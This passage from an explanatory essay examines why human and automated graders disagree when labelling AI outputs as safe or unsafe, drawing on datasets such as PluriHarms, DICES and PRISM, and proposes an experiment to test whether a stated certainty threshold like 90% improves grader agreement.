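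They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. Of 673 pairs of ratings, 240 differed by at least 15 points, but that figure overstates the inconsistency because in four of the seven pairs of similar prompts being compared, one prompt really was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs differed only in wording. In their 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12.5% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

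Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where scores for identical content differed by 15 points or more. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases don't show how often people fail to repeat a rating, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. A greeting also gives a rater very little to judge, whereas a grader with a harm policy usually has some basis for a score.

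Someone who can't reproduce a rating will also struggle to reproduce a verdict based on it. Suppose a grader's credence that an item is unsafe averages 85% but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 points. Under a fixed 90% threshold, the grader would mark the item unsafe about 27% of the time, and two of the grader's verdicts on it would match only 61% of the time, entirely because the credence varies. PluriHarms measured severity rather than credence, so its data can't show how much a grader's credence would vary.

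Dropping inconsistent graders can also change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more lenient. Part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, screening graders for consistency may leave a stricter group.

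### Working out each annotator's rules

The agreement figures don't show why people disagree. Oesterling and colleagues looked for the causes in DICES, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. DICES was designed to record how perceptions of safety vary between populations, so a large and diverse group of people rated every conversation (*DICES Dataset*, 2023).

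In the larger of the two parts of DICES, 173 people from the United States and India rated 990 conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can simulate human answers, reproduces the question they saw. The question lists several kinds of harm and asks about the last chatbot response, "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason?" This is also a verbal standard, but a much looser one than "clearly unsafe", because a slight worry could count as a reason. It asks for people's own perceptions rather than a ruling under a policy.

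Oesterling and colleagues used the smaller part, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. They did not ask these people for their reasons, partly because psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They inferred each person's rules from the labels instead:

1. They listed things that might appear in a conversation, such as a false claim presented as true, and things that either side might do, such as the model asking a follow-up question.
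2. A language model marked which of these appeared in each conversation.
3. For each annotator, a program searched for rules that reproduced that person's labels. A conversation counted as safe by default and became unsafe if it contained any one of several combinations of features.
4. They fitted rules to the labels of safety experts in the same way, then looked for rules that an annotator had and the experts lacked.

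They had checked the method on language models, whose rules they could control. GPT-4o labelled the same items twice, instructed first to treat weapons as safe and then to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules showed this difference. On ordinary labels from five language models, such rules predicted between 71% and 83% of the verdicts. People may be harder to predict, especially from only 350 labels each.

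Oesterling and colleagues found three recurring patterns in which some human annotators marked as unsafe a response that the experts had marked safe.

### Annotators who judged the wrong thing

Some people labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. They were grading the whole conversation instead of the last response. The question in the larger part of DICES emphasised the words "last chatbot response". If the smaller part had similar wording, emphasis alone did not prevent the mistake.

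A percentage wouldn't prevent this mistake either. A grader who is judging the user's message may be 99% sure that it is dangerous, and will mark the item unsafe even under a strict threshold. "At least 90% sure that the model's reply breaks the policy" is better than "at least 90% sure", but only because it names the reply. Evaluators could catch the mistake by including a few items in which the model plainly refuses a shocking request, since hardly anyone who has understood the task would mark those unsafe.

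### Cases the policy does not settle

Other annotators objected when the chatbot deflected, that is, changed the subject without refusing the user's request or correcting their claim. These annotators seem to have taken deflection as tacit acceptance of what the user said. The experts counted deflections as safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objection was reasonable, because the policy did not specify whether a deflection is an adequate response.

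A high percentage threshold can raise agreement slightly in such a case because it settles how undecided graders should answer. Suppose that 40% of graders are sure the policy forbids deflection, another 40% are sure it allows it, and the remaining 20% think either reading equally likely. If half of the undecided graders consider a deflection "clearly unsafe", the graders split evenly, and two of them agree 50% of the time. Under a 90% rule, all the undecided graders answer "safe", and agreement rises to 52%. Adding a sentence to the policy on whether a deflection counts as a violation could get nearly all the graders to agree.

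The choice of percentage also determines how most graders treat deflections, which the people writing the policy may not realize. Most graders pass deflections under the 90% rule and would fail them under a 20% rule, but in neither case has anyone decided whether a deflection is harmful.

Some annotators also flagged responses in which the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The chatbots in DICES are often friendly and non-committal, and they may express confusion or ask what the user means instead of refusing. The experts counted such responses as safe. A critic could object that a follow-up question invites the user to continue.

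A percentage threshold could create a new disagreement here. Some graders might apply it to the chance that the question itself breaks the policy, and others to the chance that the question will lead to a harmful conversation. The policy could avoid this by treating neutral questions as safe and questions that ask for more harmful detail as unsafe.

Changing the rule can affect results far more than graders' disagreements do. Tang and colleagues scored the same 200 outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro under a strict and a minimal version of the rule on what a phone agent may do without asking the user again. They rated 7.5% of the outputs unsafe under the strict version and 34.0% under the minimal one.

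### People who want different policies

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority verdicts of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

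If the two sides hold different values, both could be more than 90% sure of their verdicts, and a percentage threshold would not resolve their disagreement. But in these examples it is hard to tell whether people disagree because their values differ or because the policy is unclear. A rule on medical advice might settle the case of the tea, but whoever writes it has to decide how cautious a chatbot should be about home remedies. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes overlap. Their method identifies which responses people disagree about but not why, and they don't claim that belonging to a group causes anyone's verdict.

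### Where differing thresholds would appear

The three causes don't include differences in how sure annotators need to be before they flag a response. The method can't represent such differences because it describes each annotator by rules that either apply or don't. Suppose two annotators both think a deflection is 40% likely to be unsafe, but one flags anything above 30% and the other flags only responses above 70%. The program would probably give the first annotator an extra rule against deflections, which would look like a different reading of the policy. Some of the disagreement that Oesterling and colleagues attribute to unclear policy could therefore come from annotators using different thresholds, and giving them all the same percentage might reduce that part.

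The direction of the disagreements can help show whether two graders differ in threshold or in how they assess items. If they rank items in the same order and differ only in threshold, the grader who marks fewer items unsafe will mark only items that the other also marks unsafe. If they assess items differently, each will flag some that the other passes.

Zhou and colleagues observed both patterns in a pilot study in which two automated judges labelled 2,376 responses from one model. One judge found unsafe help in 152 responses. The other flagged 147 of those and 266 more, so nearly all the disagreements were in one direction. When the same judges labelled refusals, they disagreed on 49 responses, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other.

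The one-sided pattern shows that one judge was stricter, but not that it needed less certainty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judges may have required different amounts of practical detail before they called a response unsafe. That is a difference in severity cut-off, which setting a percentage for certainty would not remove. Evaluators can use their existing labels to make the same comparison between any two human graders. If each grader is the stricter one equally often, differing thresholds are probably not the main cause of their disagreements.

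### Five experts and thirty-two other raters

Rastogi and colleagues used their 1,000 images to compare trained experts with a broader group of 630 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. About 32 of the 630 rated each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful it was to them and how harmful it would be to others.

The groups differed slightly. When rating harm to themselves, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The probability that a randomly chosen woman would rate an image higher than a randomly chosen man would was 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest.

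Reliability across all the raters was only 0.25, so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between these broad groups. Some narrower groups were more cohesive. The youngest Black raters, for example, agreed with one another noticeably more than with everyone else. Recruiting graders from a single group would still leave most of the disagreement.

The gap between experts and other raters was larger. For about a quarter of the images, most of the experts said "safe" but the other raters judged the image unsafe. The two groups disagreed more often about images involving bias than about sexual or violent ones. One rater objected to a picture of a provocatively dressed secretary because "A secretary does not have to be a woman". When the groups disagreed about violent images, the experts had often flagged images that the other raters found harmless.

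Rastogi and colleagues interpret the conflicts over bias as a sign of possible gaps in the experts' policy. They may be right, but the two groups' different tasks may also have contributed. The experts had trained on safety policies and chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure", while the others rated harm in their own view. The same people might have answered the two questions differently. Experts are also not always the more lenient group, since in DICES, which contains text instead of images, their labels leaned more towards "unsafe" than the other raters' did.

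Groups also used the scale differently, with some choosing 0 and 4 more often and others preferring the middle. Two people who find an image equally harmful could therefore give it a 2 and a 4, and a cut-off of 3 would then produce opposite verdicts. Describing each point on the scale might bring their scores closer together, but a rule about how sure graders must be would not, because neither person is unsure.

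### Error to reduce or information to keep

When graders have to apply a written policy, two different verdicts on the same item usually mean that at least one grader has misapplied it. Such errors affect anyone who uses the labels. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of a sample from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. They estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 of its labels could change if different people relabelled it. An evaluator who sees disagreement as error will want clearer rules, better training and perhaps a shared threshold.

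The opposing view is that people disagree about safety because the same output affects them differently, and that a single label hides this. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), DICES treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules for flagging conversations that the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn that those groups object. The researchers suggest adding such rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. This can add "unsafe" verdicts but not remove them, so it would be more suitable for a test for missed harms than for a model that already refuses too much.

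Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should find out whether people's answers express a real opinion before deciding how to combine them. A person who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 isn't revealing a minority value, and averaging such ratings doesn't produce a correct rating. Repeating some items would show which disagreements persist, but someone who consistently misunderstands the question will also give stable answers.

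Much of the dispute disappears once evaluators decide what they are measuring. Graders' personal opinions of a policy are noise if evaluators want to know how often a model breaks it, but they are the data if evaluators want to know whether it covers the harms people care about. Evaluators can't easily use the same labels for both purposes, because the labels from graders who follow the policy closely won't show their objections to it. In either case, keeping every individual verdict takes little effort and lets others look for patterns that a majority label would hide.

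A shared threshold might also help researchers who want to preserve disagreement. If one group flags more outputs than another, its members may see more harm, or they may need less certainty before they object. A shared percentage would rule out the second explanation if everyone followed it. But a person's choice of threshold can reflect their values. People who are often the targets of a kind of abuse may think a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, which would justify a low threshold. If evaluators impose 90% on everyone, these people will have to pass outputs that they have good reason to flag.

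## How to test the question directly

Two radiologists applied the same written rules to 865 possible answers to medical questions for *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). They agreed on whether an answer was unsafe in 79.4% of cases and on whether it was high-risk in 59.8%, and the same radiologist flagged more answers both times. The paper attributes this to a difference in threshold, but it doesn't report how sure either radiologist was, so the one who flagged more may instead have thought the answers were more likely to be dangerous. An experiment could separate the two explanations by recording graders' credences as well as their verdicts, and could test numerical thresholds by giving different graders different instructions.

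### Instructions and policies

The experiment needs four main instructions:

| Arm | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Words | Mark the output unsafe if it is clearly unsafe under the policy. |
| Number | Mark the output unsafe if you are at least 90% sure that it breaks the policy. |
| Both | Mark the output unsafe if it is clearly unsafe under the policy, meaning that you are at least 90% sure that it breaks the policy. |
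| Words with examples | The first instruction, followed by worked examples of outputs just above and just below the line. |

All four instructions mention the policy. If only the numerical one did, it might raise agreement by telling graders what to be sure of, and researchers would wrongly attribute the increase to the percentage. The worked examples must not be test items, and the policy's authors should choose them with the same 90% threshold in mind.

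The researchers randomly assign each grader to only one instruction, because someone who has read "90%" may keep using that figure when told to flag what is "clearly unsafe". Within each instruction group, half the graders use a short harm policy and half use a detailed one. This shows whether a percentage still helps when graders have detailed rules, since such rules removed most of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

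Two more groups get the numerical instruction with 50% or 70% instead of 90%, so researchers can measure responsiveness to the threshold separately from agreement. Groups told to flag what is "probably unsafe" or "almost certainly unsafe" would show whether verbal standards can also change verdicts.

### Choosing the items

Every grader judges the same 200 items. A reasonable mix is 50 plainly safe items, 50 plainly unsafe ones and 100 borderline ones, chosen by how a separate pilot group split on them. Kern and colleagues similarly used earlier annotators' votes to make sure their sample contained tweets with different levels of disagreement.

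A test should include both borderline and clear items. A new threshold can change verdicts on borderline items, so a test without them would probably find no effect, but a test with only borderline items would exaggerate the benefit. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how annotators' own experiences affect their labels, uses only ambiguous posts by design and describes its effects as an upper bound on what a general collection would show. Clear items also reveal graders who have misunderstood the task. Researchers should report results separately for clear and borderline items, then weight them by how common each kind is in a real evaluation.

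The borderline group has to be large enough to analyse separately. Tang and colleagues had only 40 borderline outputs from phone agents, and the 95% interval for kappa on those ran from 0.57 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 on their 158 representative outputs.

The mix must also be identical in every arm, because people change their standards when the share of positive cases changes. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices to spot abnormal white blood cells, which made up half of the images at first and a fifth later. Some novices started with a block in which they were told after each answer whether it was right. In that block, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer. In the next block, without feedback, they did not.

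Other experiments have found the opposite shift. When blue dots became rare and nobody gave feedback, people started calling more of the purplish dots blue. Each grader should therefore see the items in a separately shuffled order, without feedback and without being told how many are unsafe.

### Collecting credences

To separate thresholds from assessments, the researchers ask graders how likely each output is to break the policy, from 0% to 100%. Asking this can change the graders' verdicts. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* found in three experiments that people made less accurate decisions when they had to report their confidence at the same time. The tasks were perceptual, but the finding is reason enough to ask for the verdict and the probability on separate screens.

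The order in which graders give their verdict and their credence also matters. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* models people as treating their own choice as further evidence about what is true, so choosing first can change the confidence they report afterwards. A grader who has just marked an output unsafe might raise a credence of 75% to 90%, which would make the thresholds look sharper than they are. Asking for the credence first creates a different problem in the numerical arm, because a grader who has just typed "92%" only has to compare it with 90. The instruction might then work well in the experiment but less well in ordinary grading, where nobody types a credence.

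In each group, a third of the graders should give a credence and then a verdict, another third should give the verdict first, and the rest should give only a verdict. If the last third mark a different share of items unsafe than the other graders do, asking for a credence has affected the grading.

The researchers should also compare average credences between arms, because an instruction may change how dangerous the outputs seem. In *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, the wording of the standard changed how guilty the defendant seemed.

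### Estimating each grader's threshold

Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, inferred thresholds from verdicts and credences without asking people to state a threshold. Mock jurors gave a verdict on a man accused of stealing $5,200 from a company safe, then estimated the probability that he had done it. Teitcher fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta q$$

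Here $q$ is the juror's credence and $p$ is the chance of a guilty verdict at that credence. At the threshold, $p$ is one half and the left side is zero, so the threshold is $-\alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is −12 and $\beta$ is 15, the threshold is 80%. A juror with a credence of 70% would say "guilty" 18% of the time, and one with a credence of 90% would say it 82% of the time.

Teitcher's jurors each judged one case, so the curves give only a threshold for each group. With 51 people in each group, the estimated threshold was 69% when the charge was theft and 75% when the thief had also caused a death, with standard errors of 4.6 and 3.1 points. If graders each judge 200 items, researchers can estimate a threshold for each grader. After converting these thresholds and the graders' credences to the scale of the threshold model, they can calculate the threshold spread from the thresholds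 and the assessment spread from different graders' credences for the same item.

Fitting a separate curve to each grader can fail when a grader follows the rule perfectly. If someone flags every item above 90% and none below it, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep, and the threshold could lie anywhere between the highest credence they passed and the lowest they flagged. A model that fits all the graders together, but allows each their own threshold, avoids this problem. It should also allow for people who sometimes answer "safe" when they are certain of a violation. Some of Hartsough and colleagues' participants declined to say "yes" under the reasonable doubt standard even when the evidence seemed irrefutable.

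Researchers could first use the credences in a smaller test that needs only one group of graders, the "clearly unsafe" arm. A computer would apply one threshold to all of these graders' credences, set so that the overall share of "unsafe" verdicts stays the same. The agreement among the computed verdicts estimates how much agreement a shared threshold could produce if graders applied it perfectly and nothing else changed. If this agreement is hardly higher than the agreement among the graders' real verdicts, a percentage in the instructions is unlikely to help much.

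In the numerical arms, researchers can check whether graders follow the threshold by counting verdicts that conflict with the grader's own credence, such as "unsafe" at 80% credence under the 90% rule. They should count only items with credences fairly close to the threshold, since almost any rule gives the right verdict when the credence is 5%.

### Repeating items after two weeks

Two weeks later, each grader judges 40 of the items again under the same instruction. Abercrombie and colleagues used the same interval in *Consistency is Key*, where annotators relabelled 50 disputed items for each of four language tasks. On offensive language, annotators matched their own earlier label 74.4% of the time and another annotator's label 68.3% of the time. Even if all the annotators had been copies of one person, their agreement would have averaged only 74.4%, because a person's labels vary from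 one occasion to the next. A shared threshold would raise agreement above that level only if it also made each person more consistent over time.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when people are consistent over time but disagree with each other, the disagreement reflects different perspectives, and that when they are also inconsistent over time, the items are ambiguous or the work is poor. Their own data did not confirm this. Two researchers classified items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement scores, and the researchers often disagreed about which category applied. Asking graders for their credence each time they judge an item is more informative, because it shows whether a changed verdict came from a changed assessment or from a different threshold.

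Repeats also help correct the threshold estimates for random error in the reported credences. Suppose a grader's credences average 50%, a fifth of their variance is random error, and the grader's real threshold is 80%. The fitted curve would put the threshold at about 87.5%, because the error pushes the estimate away from the average credence. An analyst who missed this could conclude that the grader was nearly following a 90% rule.

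Of the 30 people who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit almost 190 people to get repeat grades from 100, unless they paid people enough to return.

### Comparing agreement at the same rate of "unsafe" verdicts

A stricter threshold can raise agreement just by making "safe" the usual answer. The groups given 50%, 70% and 90% offer a way to remove this effect. Suppose the experiment produced these invented results:

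| Instruction | Marked unsafe | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsafe | 30% | 72% |
| At least 50% sure | 45% | 68% |
| At least 70% sure | 34% | 72% |
| At least 90% sure | 20% | 79% |

Agreement is seven points higher under the 90% rule than under "clearly unsafe", but graders under the 90% rule also mark far fewer items unsafe. A straight line between the 70% and 90% groups gives 74% agreement at the point where graders mark 30% of items unsafe, so the fair estimate of the gain is two points.

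Kappa is no substitute for this comparison, because it also depends on how common each label is.

### How many items and how many graders

For each item, the researchers subtract the agreement in one arm from the agreement in another, then average these differences over the items. Suppose that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 items, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.014$$

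A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is four percentage points.

The value of 0.2 is a reasonable guess. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of agreement across items was between 0.14 and 0.22, depending on the task. If it is 0.2 in both arms and agreement in the two arms correlates at 0.5, the differences between the arms also have a standard deviation of 0.2.

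This calculation accounts for chance in which items are chosen, but not in which graders are chosen. One unusual grader can change a small group's result. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's AC1 with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11. Adding items would not have fixed this, because the same person would have labelled those too.

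In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used ratings from real people to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one of which had 30% of its responses changed at random. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. Treating each comment's raters as a fresh sample suggested that 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but an analysis that kept the batches and their raters together needed 2,500.

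A rough formula for the standard error of the difference in agreement includes both sources of luck:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{m}}$$

Each arm has $n$ items and $m$ graders. The standard deviation of the per-item differences is $s$, and $\sigma$ is how much graders vary in their average agreement with the rest of their arm. The factor of 8 is there because both arms contribute error and because each grader belongs to many pairs, which doubles the effect of that grader's quirks on the average. The table uses 0.2 for $s$ and assumes 0.05 for $\sigma$.

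| Graders per arm | Detectable difference, 200 items | Detectable difference, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |

Röttger and colleagues' experiment, with 20 graders per arm, was large enough to detect the 21-point gain from detailed rules but would probably miss the effect of giving graders a percentage. Under the threshold model, a percentage might have raised agreement by only about 1.5 points in their group with a short definition. Using five times as many items with 20 graders per arm would hardly help. Detecting a gain that small would take about 2,800 items and 1,400 graders per arm, with every grader judging every item.

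Few evaluators would pay for such an experiment or care about a gain that small. The threshold spread is a more practical main outcome because the number should change it directly. If thresholds are normally distributed and the estimates are accurate, an experiment with 100 graders per arm giving credences could detect a fall of about a quarter in the spread. A sensible design would have eight groups of 100, one for each combination of instruction and policy. Each instruction would then have 200 graders, enough to detect a difference in agreement of about five points, averaged over the two policies.

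### What each result would mean

Researchers should write down how they will interpret the results before collecting any data. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure of consistency improved. In this table, "agreement" means agreement between graders, compared at the same rate of "unsafe" verdicts, and "accuracy" means how well verdicts match rulings by the policy's authors.

| Threshold spread | Agreement | Accuracy | Interpretation |
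|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Rises or stays the same | The number makes graders more consistent and is worth using. |
| Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Graders share a threshold but still assess items differently. |
| Falls | Rises | Falls | Graders agree more closely on the wrong line. |
| Stays the same | Hardly changes | Any result | The number has not given graders a common threshold, though it may still have moved their verdicts. |
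| Stays the same | Rises | Rises | The number has changed how graders assess items, perhaps by making them read more carefully. |

If thresholds converge but agreement doesn't rise, evaluators should work on the policy itself. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case where this outcome seems likely. Three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their reliability was poor on every factor. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and the paper traces their disagreements to different clinical principles. Experts who disagree about what a chatbot should do for a distressed user would probably still disagree under a 90% rule.

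Agreement on the wrong line is the most dangerous result, because a report that gives only agreement would present it as a success. Lyu and colleagues' measures of accuracy can reveal it. Let $H$ be the share of truly unsafe items that graders flag and $F$ the share of safe items that they flag, and let $z$ convert each share to a point on the standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

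The first measures how well graders tell unsafe items from safe ones, and the second how reluctant they are to say "unsafe".

Suppose the people who wrote the policy judge 80 of the 200 items to be unsafe. Under "clearly unsafe", a typical grader flags 64 of those 80 and 18 of the 120 safe items. Under the 90% rule, the grader flags 44 unsafe items and 5 safe ones. The value of $d'$ is about 1.9 in both cases, so the grader is no better at recognising unsafe outputs under the 90% rule. But $c$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.8, and the grader now misses 36 unsafe items instead of 16. Graders could agree more closely under the 90% rule while making the AI model look much safer than it is.

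The inferred thresholds help show what went wrong. If they cluster around 90%, the graders followed the instruction and the evaluators chose the wrong number. If they cluster around 97%, the graders misapplied the instruction, and evaluators could try different wording or training. Hartsough and colleagues' participants made this kind of error with a verbal standard when they applied "preponderance" too strictly in legal stories.

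The researchers also need a rule for interpreting a result that isn't statistically significant. They might decide beforehand that a gain in agreement of less than five points would not justify changing the instructions. If the 95% interval for the gain ran from −2 to 4 points, they could conclude that the percentage isn't worth adding just to improve agreement. If it ran from −2 to 9, the experiment would have been too small to tell whether the gain reached five points.
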